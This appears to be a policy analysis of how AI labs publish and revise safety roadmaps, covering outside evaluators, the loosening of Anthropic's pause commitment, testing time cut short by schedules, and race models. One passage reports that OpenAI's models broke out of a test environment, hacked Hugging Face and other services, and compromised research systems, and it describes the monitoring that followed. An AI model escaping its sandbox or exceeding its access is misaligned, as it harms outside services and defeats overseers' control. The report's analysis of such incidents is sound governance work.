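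Anthropic's results for its "moonshot" security projects show how much judgment grading can involve. One project prototyped how the company's research would run under extreme security. In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on matching physical security controls. A strict grader might have called this a partial success, and readers can dispute the grade only because Anthropic disclosed the omission.

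An outside reviewer doesn't have to depend on such disclosures. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对 AI 风险，Anthropic 向外部 AI 监督机构开放类员工访问权限*.

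With this access, a reviewer such as METR could check whether a goal's definition changed after the results, or whether a test left out cases that the model failed. It could also compare a public forecast with internal plans. If the roadmap listed automated research for early 2027 but the company based its budgets on 2029, METR would have reason to ask why.

A reviewer can score a series of forecasts after their dates have passed, though it can't verify a future date or score a single statement that something is "plausible." Suppose a lab gives each of ten milestones an 80 percent chance of arriving on time. If the estimates are accurate and the milestones independent, four or fewer will arrive on time in less than 1 percent of cases, so a result that poor would be strong evidence of overconfidence. In practice, one chip shortage could delay several milestones at once, so the reviewer would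 need a longer record.

METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, so readers may have to trust METR's judgment on some points without seeing the evidence. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR has also been willing to disagree. According to thezvi, it questioned a risk report's methodology, though it agreed that the risk was low.

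Accenture's position is weaker because Anthropic pays it. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A large consulting firm could survive the loss of one client, but the team that does the evaluations might not. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee from the developer.

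Reviewers also need access to the other labs. IT之家 reported in October that Sam Altman had praised the idea of embedded evaluators but OpenAI had not yet published a plan to bring any in. The White House's AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Auditors who started at OpenAI on that date would have 14 months to examine its preparations before March 2028.

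## How roadmaps are revised

An auditor who checks a developer against its own roadmap has to know which version applies. Developers move dates and rewrite or drop goals, and the new text alone rarely shows whether a change is good or bad news. Most changes fall into six categories.

| Change | What the publisher does | What an outsider learns | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Declares the goal met | The publisher considers the work done | Whether the result fits the original wording |
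| Postponement | Keeps the goal but gives it a later date | Anyone who depends on the goal must replan | Whether the work was too hard or something else came first |
| Rewording | Changes the text, usually keeping the date | The date may now refer to something different | Whether the goal became easier |
| Replacement | Sets a new goal for the same purpose | The purpose still matters to the publisher | Whether the new goal is as demanding |
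| Retirement | Openly ends a goal without claiming success or setting another | Nobody should plan around the goal any longer | Whether the work has stopped too |
| Silent removal | Drops a goal, or part of one, without notice | Nothing, unless someone kept the old text | Whether the publisher met, abandoned or forgot it |

A silently removed detail is the hardest kind of revision to plan around. A supplier who had not kept Altman's original description of OpenAI's research intern would have had no reason to ask what happened to the hundreds of thousands of chips it mentioned. Silent rewording can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's 2028 target, for example, kept its date while its description changed.

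### Anthropic's change log

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.0 of the policy doesn't require board approval for changes to the roadmap. The main check on roadmap changes is that Anthropic has to publish them. Anthropic made 12 entries in its public log between April 2 and October 19, 2026, and had added no more as of November 24. Two of the roadmap's goals concern Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and "moonshots", or experimental security projects.

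| Logged | Goal | Old date | New date | Kind of change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Launch moonshot projects | April 1 | May 15 and September 30, for the next steps | Completion | Two projects chosen and begun |
| April 2 | Write a report on data retention | April 1 | None | Completion | Report sent to leadership on March 29 |
| May 5 | Decide whether to set a new data-retention goal | May 11 | None | Completion, with no successor | Other internal processes provide enough pressure |
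| May 5 | First phase of a secure research environment (moonshot) | May 15 | September 30 | Postponement | Resources moved to a wider list of security improvements |
| July 8 | Roadmap for policymakers | July 1 | None yet | Completion | A published policy framework fulfils it |
| July 10 | Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1 | Unchanged | Rewording | To clarify when the public text needs updating |
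| July 29 | Secure research environment | September 15 | September 30 | Rewording | To correct a typing error |
| October 19 | Both moonshot projects | September 30 | None | Completion | "Broadly achieved" |
| October 19 | List of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Unchanged | Rewording | Data-centre construction makes two more areas important |
| October 19 | Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Completion | The system matched or beat the best human entries |
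| October 19 | Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1 | None | Retirement | To reflect on which alignment goals work best |
| October 19 | Two new policy goals | None | December 15, 2026 and January 15, 2027 | Replacement | To follow the policy goal completed in July |

In total, there were six completions, three rewordings, one postponement, one retirement and one replacement. Readers can check for removals missing from the log by comparing old copies of the page. Every goal listed on Anthropic's page in June was either still there in November or had an entry explaining its removal.

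The roadmap's record looks different if we count goals instead of entries. The roadmap began in February with eight goals. By October 19, Anthropic had completed four and retired one, and the other three were not yet due. Four out of five is a good record, but three of the four completed goals asked for an internal report, a choice of projects and a set of policy proposals. The fourth, on red-teaming, required solving a hard technical problem, and Anthropic completed it 87 days early. The three open goals include two of the largest, the central records of AI development and the list of security improvements. The count also excludes any goals that Anthropic redacted and relies on the company's own grades.

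### What the old wording adds

Anthropic delayed the first phase of the secure research environment by 138 days. It announced the delay ten days before the original date and said that the wider security work would do more for safety. It also now doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how far the other security work has advanced, and Anthropic has not published a measure of that.

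The delay looks less serious when compared with the February version in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which called for each moonshot to produce a working answer to its main questions within six months. The projects had begun by April 2, so September 30 was still within that period.

The same page helps in judging the October verdict of "broadly achieved", which is easier to justify for the first phase than for the whole project. The September date applied only to that first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic produced the inventory and also built prototype environments, where it ran real work to see how much productivity it would lose. It didn't report an analysis of timelines, and it put little effort into physical security, which was part of the wider project.

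Anthropic described its July change to the constitution goal as a clarification, but the new wording can also delay publication. The company had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If staff change the constitution on March 1 and deploy such a model on June 1, the deadline moves from May 30 to August 30. A reasonable argument for this is that a new constitution doesn't describe any model in use until a model trained on it is deployed, but Anthropic did not give that argument in the log.

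Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its target date, having done much of the work. The constitution was public and up to date, and the company was testing its models' behaviour against it. But Anthropic had tested its own arguments for the models' safety less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. The word "missed" doesn't appear in the log, so someone who searched only for missed goals would overlook this one.

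The archived text also records how confident Anthropic was in February. For the constitution goal, the company had high confidence only in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. It had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, in keeping the constitution up to date, and in checking training data against it. Interpretability work became a regular part of the assessments, but the company's testing of its safety arguments fell short. One goal is not enough to judge Anthropic's forecasting, but a few years of such records would be enough to start.

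### The promise to pause

The log covers changes to targets, but in February 2026 Anthropic had revised a commitment, which is more serious. The old RSP implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. GovAI quotes Anthropic's earlier description of it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this language. It kept the protections already in place but turned security against state-backed theft into a recommendation for the whole industry.

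The old promise had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

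Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker requirements and has to meet a higher standard, delaying development if necessary, when it has clear evidence that it leads the field or strong evidence that its rivals are well protected. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply. In those cases the weaker requirements now stay in force, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards.

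Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also admitted that two hopes behind the first policy had failed, because tests for dangerous abilities gave ambiguous results and governments acted slowly. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit.

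Karnofsky also thinks that if Anthropic had waited to revise its policy until it had to use the exception for a model, other developers would have learned that they could drop a safety promise once it became inconvenient. He wants people to ask whether the new policy is better, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong.

In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reached a mixed verdict. They were rather negative at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could pause as promised, keep the promise but use its exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other developers will weaken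 their promises without adopting the new reports and roadmaps.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old safety levels mattered because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it had not done what it agreed to. He reads the new policy as a plan of action that is only as good as the company's judgment. In April Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

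The two sides agree on a good deal. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise look binding. Neither thinks the company should pause just because it once wrote that it would. Their main disagreement is about whether other people had relied on the promise. If nobody had, Anthropic was only improving a plan, and readers should judge the new version on its merits. If people took jobs at Anthropic or stopped criticising it because they expected it to pause, the company let them down, even if the new policy is better.

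The old policy's text doesn't show whether people relied on its promise, because it contained both the promise and the right to revise it. Accounts from the people involved are better evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has acknowledged that he and others made the promises sound firmer than they turned out to be, and that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Thomas's account is good evidence that some people relied on the promise, since it reflects badly on both him and his employer, but it doesn't show how many of them would have chosen differently without the promise.

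### Changing a rule after falling short

A company may loosen a rule because the rule was bad or because it was hard to follow. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic doubled the interval it allowed between rounds. A week's grace would have covered the delay, but Anthropic's stated reason, in the policy's changelog, was that the shorter interval made teams run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. Anthropic still required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), regardless of how much time had passed. The longer interval therefore mattered mainly for improvements made to a model after its main training.

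The late tests were one of four shortfalls that Anthropic reported from the policy's first year. The company changed the policy's wording after three of them. The other shortfall was that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and the company began to track such gaps.

In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed the accompanying security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, which settled a staff disagreement over the meaning of "ASL-3 security" in favour of the looser reading. Anthropic explained that the main danger was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders have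 trouble telling whether a change made so close to activation corrects the standard or weakens it. Anthropic could have reduced suspicion by asking an independent reviewer to confirm the reasoning before the change took effect.

### Weaker wording at other developers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that two other developers had made changes with much less explanation. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised, around the time of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100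 percent on each criterion, giving firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments and two others reviewed them.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as the comparison industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

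xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers compared the versions:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | Outside experts may receive unredacted versions of its publications |
| Google DeepMind | A research threshold with an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
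| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that could review decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision for comparing its risks with those of competitors | May use such a comparison to justify releasing a model |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether xAI found a duty to notify the police immediately impractical or just wanted more freedom. Anthropic's February rewrite also removed an important promise, but the researchers contrast it with these revisions because Anthropic explained its reasons at length. xAI and Google DeepMind made their changes before California's SB 53 began to require a published justification.

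The comparison of wording is stronger evidence than the scores, because anyone can check it against the two versions. Small differences between scores mean little, since the paper gives two different governance scores for several companies, including 38 and 42 percent for G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The paper also assesses documents instead of practice, so xAI or Google DeepMind could have strengthened its internal work while weakening its public promises. Two companies are too few to show how often developers loosen their frameworks.

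### OpenAI's plan for GPT-5

Product schedules can change even faster, and a company may announce the changes only on social media. On February 12, 2025, Sam Altman posted on X that OpenAI would make o3, a model designed to reason through problems, part of GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He expected GPT-5 within months. On April 4, he announced that OpenAI would release o3 separately after all, along with a smaller model, o4-mini, and that GPT-5 would follow in a few months.

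Altman gave three reasons for delaying GPT-5: OpenAI had found a way to make it much better than planned, combining everything in one system had proved harder than expected, and the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. He didn't say how much each had contributed, so customers couldn't tell from his explanation whether the extra time was mainly for improvements, which would suggest a better product, or for technical trouble, which might mean another delay.

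OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16 and GPT-5 on August 7. A software firm that had stopped preparing for o3 in February would have had 12 days between the April post and the release to start again. GPT-5 came out later than Altman had first planned, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much, because his February post said only "months," which still fits a release almost six months later.

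### What makes a revision readable

Anyone who wanted to follow the GPT-5 plan had to find Altman's posts and compare them. Readers of Anthropic's roadmap don't have to do this, because Anthropic keeps the full text, target date and status of each completed or substantially changed goal, and a log gives dated reasons for the changes. Both records helped readers follow the secure research environment goal, whose target date was mistakenly shown as September 15 for nearly three months. Without the log, the correction to September 30 would have looked like a second postponement.

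Anthropic could still make its changes easier to follow. It didn't post its verdicts on the goals due September 30 and October 1 until October 19, so readers who checked in the meantime saw that the dates had passed but found no explanation. A note posted on each due date saying that the company was still assessing the work would have been enough.

Anthropic provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for most small revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since May 2025, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Version 3.0 is a complete rewrite, so a redline would be almost unreadable, but a table could list every old promise and show whether Anthropic kept it, turned it into an industry recommendation or dropped it.

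The log would also be more useful if each entry described the practical effect of the change. For the constitution goal, Anthropic could have written that the 90 days now start when it deploys a model, so the public may see a new constitution later than under the old rule.

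## Whether published dates cut safety testing short and speed up rivals

OpenAI gave itself more time to finish GPT-5 by announcing a later release. But when managers refuse to move a date, delays leave less time for the remaining work, which is usually testing. A published date could therefore lead a lab to cut safety testing short, and it could also make rival labs hurry. These claims need different evidence because the first is about how managers treat doubts among their own staff and the second is about how one company reacts to another.

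### NASA's date for the space station

Schedule pressure is the effect of a fixed date on how much checking, testing or dissent an organisation allows. The best-documented case is NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had struck the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked the accident in part to the planned date of a different launch, February 19, 2004.

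That launch was to carry Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it if the date slipped. Planners had set the date in 2001, when it was realistic. By the autumn of 2002, delays had used up most of the spare time, and NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. In the monthly briefings for NASA's chief, more than half the slides typically covered how many spare days remained.

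Managers saved days by scheduling work over holidays, doing tasks in parallel and reducing some tests of station equipment. In December they estimated the launch would be one to two months late, but kept the official date. Staff won praise for each day they saved, and nobody wanted to say the date was impossible.

The date seems to have affected which doubts people pursued. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. NASA had classified every earlier loss of this kind that it knew about as an "in-flight anomaly", which required engineers to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers made the investigation an ordinary action item, due on December 5. The next shuttle was scheduled for November 10, so it could launch before the investigation was finished. The due date then slipped until after Columbia's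 flight.

During that flight, NASA staff asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers declined to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, was also preparing a later one, and most of her questions about the foam were about how it would affect that later flight. She wrote in an email that the earlier argument for flying with the foam problem "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting that accepted that argument and had not objected.

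The board concluded that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many of the staff reported it, and the board found the staff's account better supported. But foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had called the damage an "accepted flight risk" as early as 1992. The date can't explain that complacency, though it may explain why managers passed up their last chances to question it. The board asked NASA to check its deadlines regularly, rather than give them up, to make sure that managers understood and accepted any extra risk.

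A list of safety goals can also narrow attention. Reviewers of NASA's return to flight, whose remarks SpaceRef published, thought the agency's leaders had concentrated on the board's 15 conditions for flying again and missed opportunities to address the habits behind the accident.

### Lost testing time at AI labs

Safety testing comes near the end of an AI project, so if the launch date is fixed, earlier delays leave less time for it. Suppose a lab plans 140 days of training and 28 days of safety testing before launch. If training runs 10 percent over, the testers lose 14 days, which is half their time. A lab can prevent this by promising to launch 28 days after the testers receive the finished model.

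There is much less public evidence that labs have cut testing short than there is about NASA, and the newest evidence is more about gaps in checking than lost time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on a model Anthropic released in February 2026, agrees with the decision to release the model but describes the company's process for assessing danger as "breaking down". Neither source attributes these problems to a published date.

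In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, and that some testers had less than a week for o3. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that people discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. A week before the report, Altman had announced that o3 would probably be released in a couple of weeks. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

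The effect of a shorter testing period depends on how fast testers work. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a certain danger on every day they look, and need 60 days on average. They will find it within a week about 11 percent of the time (1 − e^(−7/60)), and within 180 days about 95 percent of the time. If automation makes them ten times faster, they will find it within a week about 69 percent of the time. The number of days alone therefore doesn't show whether a shorter period means nearly the same amount of testing or far less.

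OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May 2024 launch date. One said managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

These reports rely on anonymous staff and concern product launches a few days or weeks away. They support the claim that a close launch date can cut testing short, whether or not the date is public. They are weak evidence that a research target two years away would do the same, because managers have more time to adjust.

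### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

A lab with a public target date may still pause, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its work, less than two months before its target date for an automated research intern.

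| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Shut down a service that its training runs depended on, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems |
| July and August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Restricted work on its Astra model, which might have critical hacking abilities |
| August 18 | Announced the pause, with its largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold |
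| By early September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| September 6 | Declared the intern target met |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is a large part of how labs build agents, so pausing it was a sacrifice. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

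But the pause was a weak test of schedule pressure, because it barely conflicted with the September target. OpenAI based its claim to have an intern mainly on data about how researchers used the agents they already had. The paused runs were training later models, so a manager could stop them and still expect to meet the target. The March 2028 target will be a better test, since an automated researcher presumably depends on the kind of training that OpenAI paused.

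The "pause" also affected OpenAI's overall research less than the word suggests. After the August 7 restrictions, other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power that Astra's class lost. OpenAI concluded that researchers will find other uses for computing power freed up by new controls.

The restrictions can still be useful. Work on a less dangerous model may be safer, and between July 20 and August 6 most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments went into testing safety and security improvements. The figures measure chips in use rather than progress, but they do show that a lab can promise to pause one class of model without committing to slow down overall.

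OpenAI also stopped only after an accident, so the pause doesn't show whether its managers would act on a warning before one, which was the question at NASA. Better evidence would be a case in which testers found something worrying shortly before a launch and managers postponed it.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a standard mathematical model of how competition could make labs rush. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

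The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. With *n* teams, the answer depends on what the teams know:

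- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, *s* can't exceed 1.

The first formula comes from weighing the benefit of a small cut in safety against its risk. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ per unit of safety given up, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*.

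Suppose two labs that hate to lose (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) are in a race where µ = 2. Lab A has a capability of 1.5 and lab B has 1.2.

| What the labs know | Lab A's safety | Lab B's safety | Risk of disaster for this pair | Average risk for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 0.75 | 0.6 | 25% | 33% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 42% |

Lab A wins every time, but its victory is more dangerous when it knows more. In the last row, A knows that B could drop all precautions and score 1.2. To match that score, A has to cut its own safety to 0.3 (1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2). In the row above, A knows that it is fairly strong but not that B is close behind, so it takes fewer risks.

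The result depends heavily on the gap between the labs' capabilities. If these were 1.8 and 0.6, lab A would see that B could not overtake it and would take full precautions. Without that knowledge, it would choose *s* = 0.9 and run a 10 percent risk. Lowering enmity to *e* = 0.5 cuts the first pair's risk under full knowledge from 70 to 40 percent. When enmity and µ are both low, full knowledge can be safer on average than private knowledge. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the average risk is 67 percent with full knowledge and 78 percent with private knowledge.

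The model supports a weaker warning about published dates than its best-known conclusion suggests. Labs already know a good deal about their own AI models, so publishing moves them from the second row to the third, which raises the average risk by about eight percentage points. Risk rises more when labs learn their own strength, and secrecy towards rivals can't undo that. A target such as March 2028 also reveals less about a lab's present capability than a benchmark score does. In the model, teams choose their safety level only once, so none of them can see a rival slow down and respond.

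### What later models add

When firms can respond to each other, good information can make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can each permanently stop development. Going further raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise profits by 2 percent and carry a 3 percent chance of disaster. A firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, either can stop first, knowing that the other will follow. Neither firm then develops past the point where the risk outweighs the gain.

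Slow news can undo this. If each firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in this model. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, both stopping and endless racing are possible. Faster news can then lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first, because it loses less by waiting, but news that is faster still makes stopping stable again.

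OpenAI's two-week pause involved such a delay. The company announced the pause on August 18, four weeks after shutting down the training service and after the pause had ended. A rival that wanted to pause at the same time would have needed to know in July.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, firms run no risk if they advance only as fast as safety research. Suppose two firms' profits grow 20 percent a year when both race, and safety research moves at half their racing speed. Keeping to that slower pace gives them 10 percent growth a year, so if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10 percent a year, it is worth less to both firms than the slower pace.

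Even then, neither firm may want to slow down alone. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A believable public schedule could lead both firms to pace by changing those expectations. When the risk is low, racing is the only outcome, so no announcement would help. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

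Other work disagrees about how strong the incentive to race is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if arriving first brings a large enough advantage, everyone keeps racing, however great the catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a lab that announces an early date may harm itself.

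It also matters how much danger a hurried lab imposes on others. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety moves faster but bears the risk itself, whereas in the Armstrong model every team loses the prize if there is a disaster. The 2019 model also distinguishes races with few steps left from those with many, and a published date gives rivals an estimate of how much of the race remains.

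### Whether one lab's dates have changed another's plans

These models show what could happen, but direct evidence of a lab changing its plans because of a rival's published date is hard to find. Labs do react to products that rivals have already launched. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, news outlets reported that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a strong new model.

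The chip makers that tried to beat their industry's roadmap in the 1990s are a closer precedent, but they had helped set the dates they were competing over. The dates OpenAI and Anthropic have published for research automation are about a year apart. This could mean that one company influenced the other or, equally, that both looked at the same trends. Internal plans from before and after an announcement would help settle this, and evaluators who work inside the labs may eventually see them.

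A rival's decision to slow down has had no obvious effect either. After OpenAI's pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had not had OpenAI's accident, so its answer doesn't prove that it would refuse to join a general slowdown.

### The case for slowing down together

Leaders of several labs have said they would welcome a coordinated pause or slowdown. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research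 and institutions can catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki had already written in June that an international organisation should eventually coordinate the leading AI projects, and that one of its goals should be to make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. Kahn reports that in September Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the labs' safety frameworks. But he also thought the need to build defensive systems was the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

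A shared timeline could remove labs' main reason for refusing to slow down, the fear of doing it alone. Suppose three labs announce that none will begin a training run above a certain size before September 1, and each has outside evaluators who report every week. If one lab starts early, the others find out within a week and lose at most that much time. Without the reports, they might not find out until the model is finished ten months later. The date also gives safety researchers and regulators a known period in which to prepare. A timeline has these benefits only if outsiders can check what each lab is doing now, which a forecast of when a lab will reach some ability doesn't let them do.

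Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a date of January 15, 2027 for the company's policy framework on the pace of development. The company's existing proposals concentrate on blocking the release of dangerous systems. The new framework would address speed directly, because automated research could move faster than governments or safety measures can.

### What to measure

Computing power is the easiest measure to use in setting a speed limit on AI development, but it may miss much of the progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run using the same amount of computing power would do nine times as much work in two years as it does today. Limiting computing power would still have some effect because, according to OpenAI, it is one of the constraints on progress in AI research.

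Measuring ability directly is harder. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale measures it in equal steps, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A model that rises from 40 to 60 percent on a test has not necessarily improved as much as one that rises from 60 to 80. A rule that allowed "20 points a year" could therefore permit a large improvement one year and almost none the next. Labs could avoid this problem by agreeing to pause when a model gains particular abilities, but those are capability thresholds, and it is difficult to judge when a model has crossed one.

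### Karnofsky's doubt

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that some companies not far behind the leaders in the race to build powerful AI would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He does not think of the race as a coordination problem, in which each lab would slow down if it were confident that the others would. Companies looking for such an opportunity could use a shared timeline to learn when their competitors will pause.

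These companies resemble the firms in *Racing to Ruin* that never stop. In that model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, which supports Karnofsky's concern. The statements of September 2026 are some evidence against his view, but the leaders who made them gave up little by doing so and do not speak for every company near the frontier. Karnofsky allowed that the situation could change, and did not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. His argument is strongest against voluntary schedules, because a government that could inspect every lab and penalise early starts would not need reluctant labs to agree.

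### The limits set by competition law

Even willing labs can't simply agree to slow down, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. The European Union's treaty explicitly prohibits agreements that "limit or control" technical development.

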